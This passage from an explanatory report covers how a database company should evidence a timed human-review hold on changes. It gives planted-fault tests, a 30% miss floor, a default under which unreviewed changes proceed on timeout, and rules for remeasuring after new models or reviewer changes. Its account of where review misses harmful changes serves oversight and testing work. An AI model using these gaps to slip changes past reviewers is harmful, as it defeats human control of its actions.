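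| Ask for | What the database company should be able to show |
|---|---|
| The timeline | A 12-minute hold, less 1 minute for notification and 1 for cancelling, with logged queueing times |
| The timeout default | Unreviewed changes proceed, so every late review of a harmful change counts as a miss |
| The range of times tested | 1 to 30 minutes, with the number of planted changes, reviewers and different faults, and the planting rate |
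| Any extrapolation | No single figure for deadlines over 30 minutes, or results from curves with and without a floor |
| The miss floor | 30%, with an interval of 20–39%, and the share of harmless changes cancelled |
| The use of a prior | The estimate with and without the nuclear curve |
| The trigger for remeasurement | A list of events that cancel the old result, and the name of the person who acts on them |

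The events that prompt remeasurement should include a change of reviewers and a large rise in volume, as well as a new model, filter or review display. The company doesn't have to repeat the whole experiment each time. Assuming the reviews are independent, about 60 finished reviews of planted changes give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss floor from 30% to 45%. At 400 planted changes a year, collecting those reviews takes about two months. If a new model arrives every three months, the company will have an up-to-date check only about a third of the time, unless it plants more changes just after each release or keeps the old model running until the check is complete.
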